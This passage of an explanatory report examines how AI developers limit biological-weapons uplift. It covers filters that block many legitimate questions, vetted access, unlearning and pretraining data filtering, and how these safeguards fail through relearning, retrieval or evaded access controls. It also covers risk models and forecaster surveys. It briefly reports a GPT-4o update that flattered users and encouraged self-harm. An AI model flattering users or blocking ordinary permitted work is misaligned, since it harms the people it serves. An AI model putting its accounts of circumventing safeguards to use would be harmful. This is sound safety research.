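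Even an accurate filter will mostly block honest people if attackers are rare. Suppose that one biology question in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and that a filter blocks 95% of attackers' questions and 5% of everyone else's. For every attacker's question it stops, it will block more than 500 legitimate ones. That could be justified to prevent a pandemic, but not to withhold something the attacker could find in a library.

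### Who is asking

Vetted access is meant to reduce this drawback by giving some users answers that others can't have. It directly addresses the problem that the same answer can be safe to give one person and dangerous to give another. A developer can keep a cautious filter for the public while giving a vaccine laboratory the help it needs.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run programmes that check who a user is before allowing access to advanced capabilities and monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour, according to The Irish Times. The need for these programmes is obvious with Anthropic's Fable model, which hands most biology and chemistry requests to an older model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested building on the procedures drug companies already use for handling dangerous biological material.

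NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a similar system for specialised tools. It sets out risk levels, criteria for legitimate users, and ways to verify users' identities. Low-risk tools could then stay open to everyone, and only users of riskier ones would go through checks.

If developers followed *BioTIER*'s advice, verified scientists could get answers to the 149 prompts in the middle set, but nobody should need vetting for the 144 harmless ones. Students, independent researchers and scientists at little-known institutions may find it hard to prove they are legitimate, so a developer that relies on vetting to make up for a crude filter would shift the burden of over-refusal onto them.

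Vetting also establishes people's identities more easily than their intentions. SecureBio warns that approved users may share their accounts, impostors may get through, and institutions differ in how well they supervise their staff. Other fields use identity checks based on institutions, but nobody has used them systematically for AI and biosecurity.

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that between December and August it had disrupted five possible cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). Two involved researchers who wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic found it difficult to determine intent and did not treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat, but it linked significant dual-use research to "state actors of concern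 who routinely evade our access controls".

Anthropic concludes that it needs information about accounts and institutions and must keep enough data to detect misuse afterwards. These measures would make impersonation harder, but they would be less effective against a government laboratory that can supply scientists with real credentials, or against someone like the head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, whose doctoral studies in virology might have helped him pass a credentials check.

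## Can hazardous knowledge be kept out of a model that still knows biology?

Researchers can greatly weaken a small model's hazardous knowledge with little effect on its general knowledge. It is much less clear that a model can lose the hazardous part of virology and stay good at the rest, and nobody seems to have published a success in a frontier-size model.

Experiments of this kind test whether the boundary that specialists draw between hazardous and ordinary biology also exists inside a model. The two are entangled if a model that loses hazardous knowledge also gets worse at ordinary biology, and separable if only its scores on hazardous topics fall, at least for the kinds of biology tested. The choice of test matters because a model could lose most of its virology and still do well on questions about photosynthesis.

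Hazardous and harmless knowledge are probably partly entangled in a model, because the same parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it learns about many subjects. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that hazardous and harmless scientific tasks share vocabulary and reasoning, so a change meant to remove one can damage the other.

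To measure how much hazardous and ordinary questions overlap inside a model, Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, recorded the internal state of a 14-billion-parameter model just before it answered each question, then plotted the states in two dimensions. The region that held 90% of the hazardous questions also held 43% of the questions from an ordinary virology test. Each state consists of 5,120 numbers, so the plot discards most of the information, and the two groups may be easier to separate than the plot makes them look.

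### Unlearning after training

Unlearning starts with a finished model and tries to remove one subject from it. The creators of WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous concepts, published a method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) alongside the test in 2024. It uses one collection of hazardous text and one of harmless text:

1. The researchers run hazardous text through the model and look at its activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces while processing the text.
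2. They adjust the parameters so that hazardous text produces a fixed random pattern instead, which leaves the later layers with nothing meaningful to work on.
3. At the same time, they penalise any change in the activations that harmless text produces.

Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors, D + αR. D is how far the model's activations on hazardous text are from the random pattern, and R is how far its activations on harmless text are from the original model's. A larger α protects ordinary knowledge better but removes less hazardous knowledge. If the two kinds of knowledge were fully separable, both errors could reach zero.

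In practice, removing hazardous knowledge from a model also lowers its performance on harmless questions. When Lee and colleagues applied RMU, an unlearning method, to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, its score on the biology questions in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, fell from 79.2% to 22.9%, about what guessing among four options would give. Its average on ordinary biology, virology and non-science questions fell from 79.7% to 72.7%. The drop in that average was much larger for Phi-4, a Microsoft model of the same size, which fell from 73.2% to 52.0%. Since the damage varies so much between models, some of it probably comes from the method rather than from hazardous and ordinary knowledge being inseparable.

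Unlearning also tends to hide knowledge rather than remove it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites a series of studies in which a small amount of further training restored the knowledge. A model that had lost the knowledge would need about as much training to relearn it as it needed to learn it the first time.

### Filtering the training data

Another approach is to remove hazardous text from the data before training. The most detailed public test of this is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by a team mainly from AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the training data between them, so any systematic difference between the models comes from the filter.

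The models were first trained on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of general web text. In a second phase, called annealing, they were trained on another 50 billion tokens with a much higher share of scientific and instructional writing.

The filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of about 6,000 terms that another language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific papers on hazardous topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the data. The rest went to a small classifier, trained on labelled examples to separate documents about hazardous topics from those that just used some of the same words. Both stages together took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

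O'Brien and colleagues compared two versions of the filter. The "strong" filter used only the list of terms and dropped every document it caught. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The "weak" filter worked the same way in the first phase, but in the second it also used the classifier and removed 4.96%. The researchers replaced the removed documents with scientific documents that the list had caught but the classifier had cleared.

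In the first phase, the list removed about 35 million of about 410 million documents, and most of those removed were probably harmless. In the second phase, the classifier cleared nearly half of what the list had caught. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little.

EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the web page for one of the models, gives the scores. For the first column, the researchers dropped WMDP questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because always picking the longest option scores 46% on the original test. For the second column, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score about 25% in both. MMLU is a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects.

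| Model | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% |

Circuit breaking is applied after training and, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. The version in the table also trains the model to resist attacks on those activations.

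When the answer options were shown, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above guessing and the model with the weak filter scored 9 points above, so the filter removed about half of the measurable knowledge. When the options were hidden, it removed about 84%. The strong filter reduced the score with hidden options to the level of guessing, but also lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

This looks like good evidence that hazardous biology is separable, but the test of ordinary biology was easy. MMLU is mostly about other subjects, so O'Brien and colleagues also looked more closely at its high-school and college biology questions. They describe the effects on general abilities as minor. They left virology and medical genetics out of this check because those subjects overlapped too much with the hazardous test. The experiment therefore shows that a model can lose hazardous knowledge and keep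 textbook biology, but not that it would still be useful to a virologist, who is most likely to suffer if hazardous and ordinary biology are entangled.

The filter also had an advantage it would not have in real use, because its list of terms and many of the classifier's examples came from the same WMDP collection of papers as the test questions. A filter tailored to one test may be less effective against hazardous knowledge that the test doesn't cover.

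O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false information about biological threats, hoping to make the true information harder to learn later. This added little to the effect of filtering, and the model's score on the hazardous questions often rose. They suspect that biology-themed text helped it guess the answers.

### How well the filtering lasted

A filtered model can still learn the missing subject through further training. O'Brien and colleagues tested how quickly by training their models on about 300 million tokens of papers on the hazardous topics, over 10,000 steps. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the paper, reports that every model's score on those topics rose, but the filtered models stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered level after only a small amount of this training. Circuit breaking,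 unlike filtering, also wore off during ordinary further training, such as a company might do to adapt a model to its own documents.

Filtering held up through 300 million tokens of further training, more than ten times as long as the methods applied after the original training. But that is only about one part in 1,800 of the models' original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a large amount in absolute terms. They think good text on the subject would be harder to obtain than computing power, but say that nobody understands well how much effort this would take. No combination of defences they tried held up against every attack.

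### Anthropic's narrower filter

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, describes a similar experiment at Anthropic that covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. A small language model scored each document for harmfulness, and the researchers removed documents above a chosen score and trained new models on the rest.

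At Anthropic's preferred setting, accuracy on hazardous WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because it counts only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Two-thirds of the measurable knowledge therefore remained. The model's scores on general knowledge, code, prose, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not drop significantly.

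A mild filter does almost no damage to the model's other abilities but removes little hazardous knowledge. When Anthropic made the filter stricter, performance in ordinary chemistry and biology fell first and furthest, as one would expect if hazardous knowledge were entangled with those sciences.

Chen and colleagues also found that hazardous text is hard to recognise. They built six kinds of classifier, and a larger model that followed written instructions was the most accurate on artificial test documents. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained without a filter. They suggest that real documents differ from the artificial ones, and that harm may be too subtle to define in short instructions.

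*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a broader review, concludes that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering has lasting effects but that filtering out a niche topic does not. Its lead authors also led *Deep Ignorance*, so the review is not an independent assessment of that paper. If they are right, a narrow filter may not keep out hazardous knowledge, which is a small part of biology, and a broad filter would also remove a lot of useful science.

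### Finer filters and newer methods

A long article on public health may contain one hazardous paragraph, and a whole-document filter has to keep or discard the entire article. Rathi and Radford instead removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

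Removing individual tokens from the training data harmed a model's knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. The largest token-filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on biology or other subjects. They predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth.

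This is encouraging because medicine and biology are closely related. But medicine is a large subject with fairly clear boundaries, and plenty of text is obviously medical. The dangerous part of virology is much smaller and harder to define.

Developers can also try to control where a model stores its knowledge of a subject. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), researchers reserved some of a model's parameters for biology during training and erased them afterwards. They compared this with one filter that removed only biology articles and another that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. For the same loss of general knowledge, their method removed more biology than either filter and did less damage to the neighbouring sciences. A developer could keep a copy from before the erasure for approved scientists, so one training run would produce two models.

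*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. Normal training adjusts a model to predict text better, and *DETER* alternated this with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much further training text as a model that had only been through filtering to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical papers. Medicine was again the stand-in for hazardous knowledge, so this shows that relearning can be made much slower, but not that the method can pick out a small dangerous topic.

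Developers of biological design tools already filter their data. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, excludes many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that findings about language models may not carry over to these tools. It tests this by training protein models of several sizes on differently filtered data and measuring how much computation it takes to restore the ability lost to filtering.

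### Keeping the knowledge but restricting its use

Lee and colleagues, who work at the Korean company NAVER, think removal is the wrong aim. Their method, Token Inoculation (July 2026), leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model and trains it to use that knowledge only when a special marker is present. It has two stages:

1. The researchers give the model more text about hazardous biology, with the marker placed in front of each sentence that an automatic score rates as hazardous. At their preferred setting, this was 40.5% of the sentences.
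2. They then train it on hazardous questions. With the marker, the model learns to give the answer, and without it, the model learns to refuse the same question.

The company that runs the model controls the marker and leaves it out for ordinary users, so they get refusals. Lee and colleagues found that typing the marker into a question did not prevent the refusals.

One study compared several methods on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using questions without answer options. Other AI systems judged the replies, including whether replies to hazardous questions contained detail that someone could act on.

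| Method | Hazardous questions answered correctly | Hazardous replies with usable detail | Virology questions answered correctly | Virology questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 0% |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| Refusal training alone | 2.0% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| RMU | 8.4% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 0% |

Token Inoculation kept more virology than the other methods, but it refused almost a third of the ordinary virology questions, which is another sign of entanglement. RMU never refused a virology question but got many more of them wrong, and some of its wrong answers to hazardous questions still contained usable detail. These figures come from a single run of each method, so small differences mean little.

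The paper's summary also makes the method sound more consistent than it was. It reports a hazardous score near 18%, with 93% of general performance kept, across models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, but those figures are for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model ended with a hazardous score of 30.2% and kept only 78% of its general performance, measured on the same mix of biology, virology and non-science questions.

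Lee and colleagues argue that a model has to know hazardous material well to refuse it precisely. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the second stage from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing dangerous questions without refusing ordinary virology, although the correlation was moderate (0.54).

Rathi and Radford's results seem to contradict this, since their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. But their task was different. A model only has to recognise the subject to refuse everything about medicine, whereas Lee and colleagues wanted it to tell apart two kinds of virology question that look alike. A model may not need the filtered knowledge for the first task, but lacking it may make the second harder.

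Token Inoculation is easier to revise than filtering. If the definition of hazardous knowledge changes, a developer that filtered its data has to train a new model from scratch. With Token Inoculation, it would have to repeat only the two later stages. But the knowledge remains in the model, so the method offers no protection if someone steals the parameters or the developer publishes them.

### Knowledge a model has not memorised

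Removing knowledge from a model's parameters does not stop it from using that knowledge when it comes from somewhere else. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of scientific papers. Filtered models did little better than guessing when they saw only the question, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when they also saw the summary. An agent that can search the web might find such a passage without the user's help.

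O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little in such cases, because a person with the same search tool could find the passage too. This is fair for a simple fact, but a beginner may still need a model's help to find and apply the passage.

The same weakness could be useful to a company that runs its own model. It could train the model on filtered data and connect it to a database of sensitive papers only for scientists it has vetted. The public version would then contain less of the hazardous knowledge, and the company would not need a second model for the scientists.

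Filters also miss some material, and models can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents. A model that is good at reasoning might also work out a missing fact from the ordinary biology around it, much as the scientists who discovered it did. The filtering experiments mostly measured whether models could predict text or answer exam questions, and O'Brien and colleagues' models could not follow instructions or work as agents, so we can infer almost nothing from these experiments about what a strong reasoner could reconstruct.

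### Open-weight models

Companies such as Anthropic keep their models on their own computers, so they can replace one that turns out to be dangerous. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. This lets researchers study it freely and lets users keep their data private, but its developer cannot see what people do with it. If the developer finds a serious problem, it can stop offering the model but cannot remove the copies people already have. Casper and colleagues mention gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with more than 3 million downloads a month.

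Vetting, account monitoring and conversation filters all depend on the developer's control of the model, so they offer little protection once its weights are public. The main protection left is the model's lack of hazardous knowledge, so filtering hazardous material out of the training data matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. Even if filtering only makes relearning slow and expensive, it may still stop people who lack the data or skill to do it.

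Open-weight models also trail closed ones by only 6 to 12 months, according to estimates cited by Casper and colleagues, though these date from 2024 and 2025 and the gap may have changed since. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger protections in May 2025, so on those estimates, open-weight models about as capable would have appeared between November 2025 and May 2026. General ability is only a rough guide to skill in biology, but an open-weight model with almost no safeguards may reach the same capability threshold within a year of a heavily safeguarded closed model.

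### Would it work in a frontier model?

The public evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and stopped once the unfiltered version reached 50% on the full WMDP biology test. OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% in 2024. Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and Anthropic describes its own only as "medium". Lee and colleagues used models with up to 14 billion parameters, but their method does not remove anything.

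The best-documented attempt in a larger model had discouraging results. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for its gpt-oss models, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). The larger of the two has about 120 billion parameters. Casper and colleagues cite a later study that found a filter applied to gpt-oss ineffective. They think whether a filter works may depend on its details, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so outsiders cannot tell whether this one failed because of the model's size or because it was too narrow.

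In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering had a greater effect as models grew, with no sign of levelling off by 1.8 billion parameters. But larger models also learn more from each example, so they might learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models need stricter filters.

Large developers could settle this question because they can afford to train big models twice, with and without a filter. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI and worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that these developers avoid discussing their training data because of competition and copyright, and that outsiders cannot know whether they have already tried.

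## Why do researchers disagree about the threshold?

Researchers mostly accept the same test results but disagree about whose abilities a model has to raise before the risk becomes serious, whether a lack of knowledge is what holds attackers back, and what developers should do while the evidence is incomplete. There is so little data on these questions that reasonable people can draw opposite conclusions from the same trial.

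### Three positions

Some researchers think concern is already warranted. A 2025 AI Frontiers commentary on the Virology Capabilities Test makes the boldest version of this case. It argues that the risk used to be low because only a few hundred virologists came from top programmes, and they had no wish to start a pandemic. If language models give the same skills to hundreds of millions of people, it argues, the chance of a deliberate release grows "by orders of magnitude". Anthropic's Dario Amodei similarly worries, in an essay quoted by Transformer, that AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He thinks that if enough of them had an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

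The 2026 trials have not changed this view much. Several SecureBio researchers helped write *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, whose online summary describes "a substantial narrowing of the barrier to expert-level biological knowledge". This claim is more careful than "orders of magnitude" because it is about knowledge, not attacks. Panjabi (2026) reports in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* that in September 2026 Amodei urged the UN Security Council to back a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

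By contrast, Aidan Peppin, of the AI company Cohere, and twelve colleagues reviewed the research in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and concluded that popular concerns "are not supported by the available scientific evidence". Their best argument is that gathering information is only an early stage of an attack, and they found no study that measured how help with that stage affects the later ones. They also wrote that dismissing the risk would be "irresponsible". One of them, Stephen Casper, later helped lead the *Deep Ignorance* experiments on filtering training data, so researchers who doubt the evidence can still work on safeguards.

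Peppin and colleagues do not appear to have published a joint update since the trials. The best new support for their position comes from Active Site, which says its laboratory result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect" in mid-2025. Steph Batalis of CSET made a different argument to Transformer in February 2026: "Having the skill set doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon." Benchmark scores can't refute that, but it is less reassuring if the number of people with the skill set becomes very large.

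A third group thinks help for trained people matters more than help for novices. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the Active Site trial, argues that "expert uplift matters more, and it matters first." Trained people know what to ask and can judge the answers, so they should benefit from a better model well before beginners do. A developer that waits for a beginner to succeed in a trial will therefore be warned too late.

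Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, said in October 2026 that AI amplifies existing expertise and does not remove the need for it. Her comments appear in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian account of a Guardian report. AI can increasingly help both experts and people with less expertise at the same time. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that let more people use specialised biology tools and also "raise the ceiling" for experts, who can test far more designs than before.

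### A simple model of the risk

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether the many people with few resources pose a greater biological threat than the few powerful actors. They treat an attack as a chain of steps and assume the attacker has to complete every one. Powerful actors are rare but more likely to complete each step.

Whether experts or novices cause most of the successful attacks can depend on how many steps an attack takes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an expert gets through any given step 90% of the time and a novice 50% of the time, that there are 50 novices for every expert, and that each person is equally likely to try. With ten steps, an expert succeeds 35% of the time and a novice about 0.1% of the time. The expert is more than 350 times as likely to succeed, so experts cause most of the successful attacks even though novices outnumber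 them. With three steps, an expert succeeds 73% of the time and a novice 12.5% of the time. The expert is then only about six times as likely to succeed, so novices cause most of the successful attacks.

The abstract of *Who Should We Fear More* reports that if an attack happens, the likely culprit is a powerful actor, but that less powerful actors can quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of steps in an attack falls. A language model that completes a step for its user in effect reduces that number.

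For comparing novices with experts, the chain can be reduced to three numbers:

expected successes a year = people × chance of an attempt × chance of success

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 novices might consider an attack, each has a 1% chance of attempting one in a given year, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. That gives 0.01 expected successes a year, or one a century. Twenty experts with the same 1% chance of attempting an attack, but a 5% chance of success per attempt, would also give 0.01 expected successes a year.

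The table adds uplift. For novices, it uses factors of 1.42, the Active Site trial's pooled estimate for a typical laboratory task, and 2.62, the top of that estimate's 95% interval. The experts' factor of 2 is invented, because nobody has published a laboratory trial with experts.

| Assumptions | Novices, successes a year | Experts, successes a year | Greater source of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | Equal |
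| Novice uplift 1.42, expert uplift 2 | 0.0142 | 0.0200 | Experts |
| Novice uplift 2.62, expert uplift 2 | 0.0262 | 0.0200 | Novices |
| Novice uplift 1.42, expert uplift 2, but 2,000 novices | 0.0284 | 0.0200 | Novices |

The trial's margin of error is wide enough to reverse the ranking. Doubling the number of novices would also reverse it, and nobody knows the number of potential attackers to within a factor of two. So would raising the novices' chance of making an attempt from 1% to 2%.

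Using 1.42 for a whole attack is also a simplification. If an attack needed three laboratory tasks and a model independently improved the odds on each by a factor of 1.42, the combined uplift would be 2.86 (1.42 cubed). But if some later stage stops almost everyone, the overall chance of success stays tiny however much the model helps in the laboratory.

The last factor is severity, the number of deaths per success. Multiplying it by the expected number of successes gives expected deaths. If a novice's success would kill 1,000 people and an expert's 10,000, the last row of the table becomes 28 expected deaths a year from novices and 200 from experts, so experts are again the greater danger. With a contagious virus, the number of deaths may depend much less on who released it, in which case novices would remain the greater danger.

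### Estimates with real numbers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) has a fuller version of this model for one scenario, in which an individual or very small group causes an epidemic. Righetti's model has six parameters, including how many people could make a virus, how many would try, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic and how many people would die. He estimated them from past cases, interviews and a survey.

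Righetti supposed that AI raised by ten percentage points the share of people with science or engineering bachelor's degrees who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths per year would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower median estimates, with the chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

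These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the chance with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%. The Active Site trial did not find the ten-point rise he assumed, although the upper end of its interval was about that high. His figures are most useful for showing which assumptions matter. For instance, he assumed that science graduates would be twice as likely to try once AI made them more capable, so his model does not treat ability and intent as independent.

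### What forecasters expect

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect AI to match such a team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

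In a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the Active Site trial. All three groups overestimated how many novices would succeed.

| Who | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median forecast | 30% | 40% |
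| All 77 forecasters, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, perhaps because people who have practised a skill for years forget how hard it was to learn. There were only 17 of them, so the result could also be due to chance.

Forecasters expected models to take much longer to do well on a written test than they did, which on its own would suggest that experts are too relaxed. But forecasters also expected novices to do much better in a laboratory than the novices actually did, which on its own would suggest that experts are too worried.

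Learning the result modestly lowered the median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Parry and colleagues also asked how estimates would change if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. The median would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift would only about double the risk, so forecasters evidently think much of the risk comes from things the trial did not measure. The definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents, which may be part of the reason.

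Forecasters don't expect a success rate near 25% soon. After seeing the 2025 results, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. A rate near 25% would test whether people change their minds as they said they would.

Experts in the first survey said that the risk would rise to 1.5% if a model matched a top team on the virology test. Months after o3 had done so, the median starting estimate in the second survey was still 0.3%. The participants and questions were not identical, so the gap doesn't prove that experts were inconsistent, but people may also find a test less alarming once a model has passed it.

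Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the second survey, a quarter of forecasters initially put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter at 1% or higher, a 200-fold difference. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives reasons for trusting superforecasters over subject experts on such questions, including signs that people who predict catastrophe tend to be too pessimistic in general. But it calls the evidence on track records scant, and its main example is a study of forecasts about economic development programmes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, treats as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate uplift at all, though its example is a step in a cyberattack.

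### What company leaders and officials say

Public statements became more alarmed in 2026. Bill Gates said that AI had crossed several thresholds that year, including one for biological attacks, Panjabi reports. Ken McCallum, the head of the British intelligence service MI5, warned that AI could make it easier for terrorists to get biological weapons or could produce unknown pathogens, according to Digi24. In *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, Chivers (2026) cites the Financial Times for an AI safety expert's warning of "a 'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio", meaning a sudden jump like the one Anthropic's Mythos model made in finding software flaws.

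But *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, notes that quite a few scientists think current measures are sufficient. Panjabi agrees with Gates that AI has crossed a line in design, but argues that a person still needs DNA, equipment and a laboratory to make anything, and that AI has not removed those barriers.

Even people looking at the same cases disagree. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* collects reactions to the five cases of possible misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist from the Institut Pasteur, thought people could have done everything in them without AI, though he accepted that AI puts such work within reach of more people. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, said nobody could tell from the report whether the research had any link to a weapons programme. Kevin Esvelt of MIT did not think the cases pointed to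 an imminent attack but was very worried by the combination of AI, fragile medical supply chains and falling trust in public institutions.

Wain-Hobson thinks people with security or public health backgrounds were more worried than academics. That fits each group's work, but he campaigns against risky virology and was describing people journalists had chosen to quote. All these statements are evidence of opinion. Company leaders and intelligence chiefs may have seen results that others have not, but they also have reasons to emphasise the danger, and outsiders can't tell how much each of these influences what they say.

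### Which people matter most?

A commenter on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* defends the focus on novices because they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would kill millions given the chance, the 300 million people in the United States include about 300 such people, while the country's 200,000 biology PhDs include only 0.2 on average. An expert would then have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to be equally dangerous.

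The post's author replies that experts will give the earlier warning, and that malicious experts do exist. Trained people ran Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The commenter also assumes that intent is equally common in both groups. Righetti instead assumes that someone with a doctorate in laboratory biology is about ten times as likely to try to make a virus as someone with a science bachelor's degree. If so, experts would need a much smaller advantage in skill.

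Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that novices hardly matter for the worst catastrophes. He says that how well a new agent spreads depends mostly on the population it enters, so nobody can predict it from the design alone. Developers would therefore need large, slow and expensive tests, which only a well-resourced programme could run. He thinks this testing is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier steps.

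Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says put most of the danger among biohackers and graduate students. But they write in their abstract that a powerful actor is the more likely culprit unless the chain is short, so the two papers disagree less than he suggests. His argument also applies mainly to new agents, so it supports a high bar for developers' upper thresholds but has little bearing on the lower ones, which concern known weapons.

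The most helpful evidence on this disagreement would come from a laboratory trial that gave the same model to beginners, science graduates and experienced researchers, and compared each group with similar people working without a model. If the experienced researchers gained little, the case for watching them first would be much weaker. If they gained a lot while beginners still failed, developers that test only beginners would be testing the wrong group.

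### Is knowledge what attackers lack?

Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy argues in the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole* that tacit knowledge matters, because having the recipe for a soufflé does not mean you can bake one. He also considers the cultural prohibition on biological weapons an obstacle, and a model's scientific knowledge does not weaken that prohibition.

Jasper Götting of SecureBio thinks people underestimate how much it helps to have information put together for them. He told Transformer that there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between asking a question and getting the whole answer, and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

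Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from how few people are capable now. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials, and take this as a sign that the barriers are formidable. AI Frontiers argues that wider access would be so dangerous because so few people are capable. The number does not show how much of the barrier is knowledge, which a model can supply, and how much is practice, equipment or materials, which it mostly can't.

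The dispute over tacit knowledge is hard to settle with past cases, but better models will provide a natural test. A lack of knowledge was probably the main obstacle if novices' success in the laboratory rises sharply with no more practice than before, and probably wasn't if their success stays near 5% while scores on written tests keep rising.

### Which baseline is fair?

Peppin and colleagues want studies to compare language models with existing tools such as the internet. They write that every such study they found showed no significant increase, although their table lists the significance of Anthropic's Claude 3 result as unclear.

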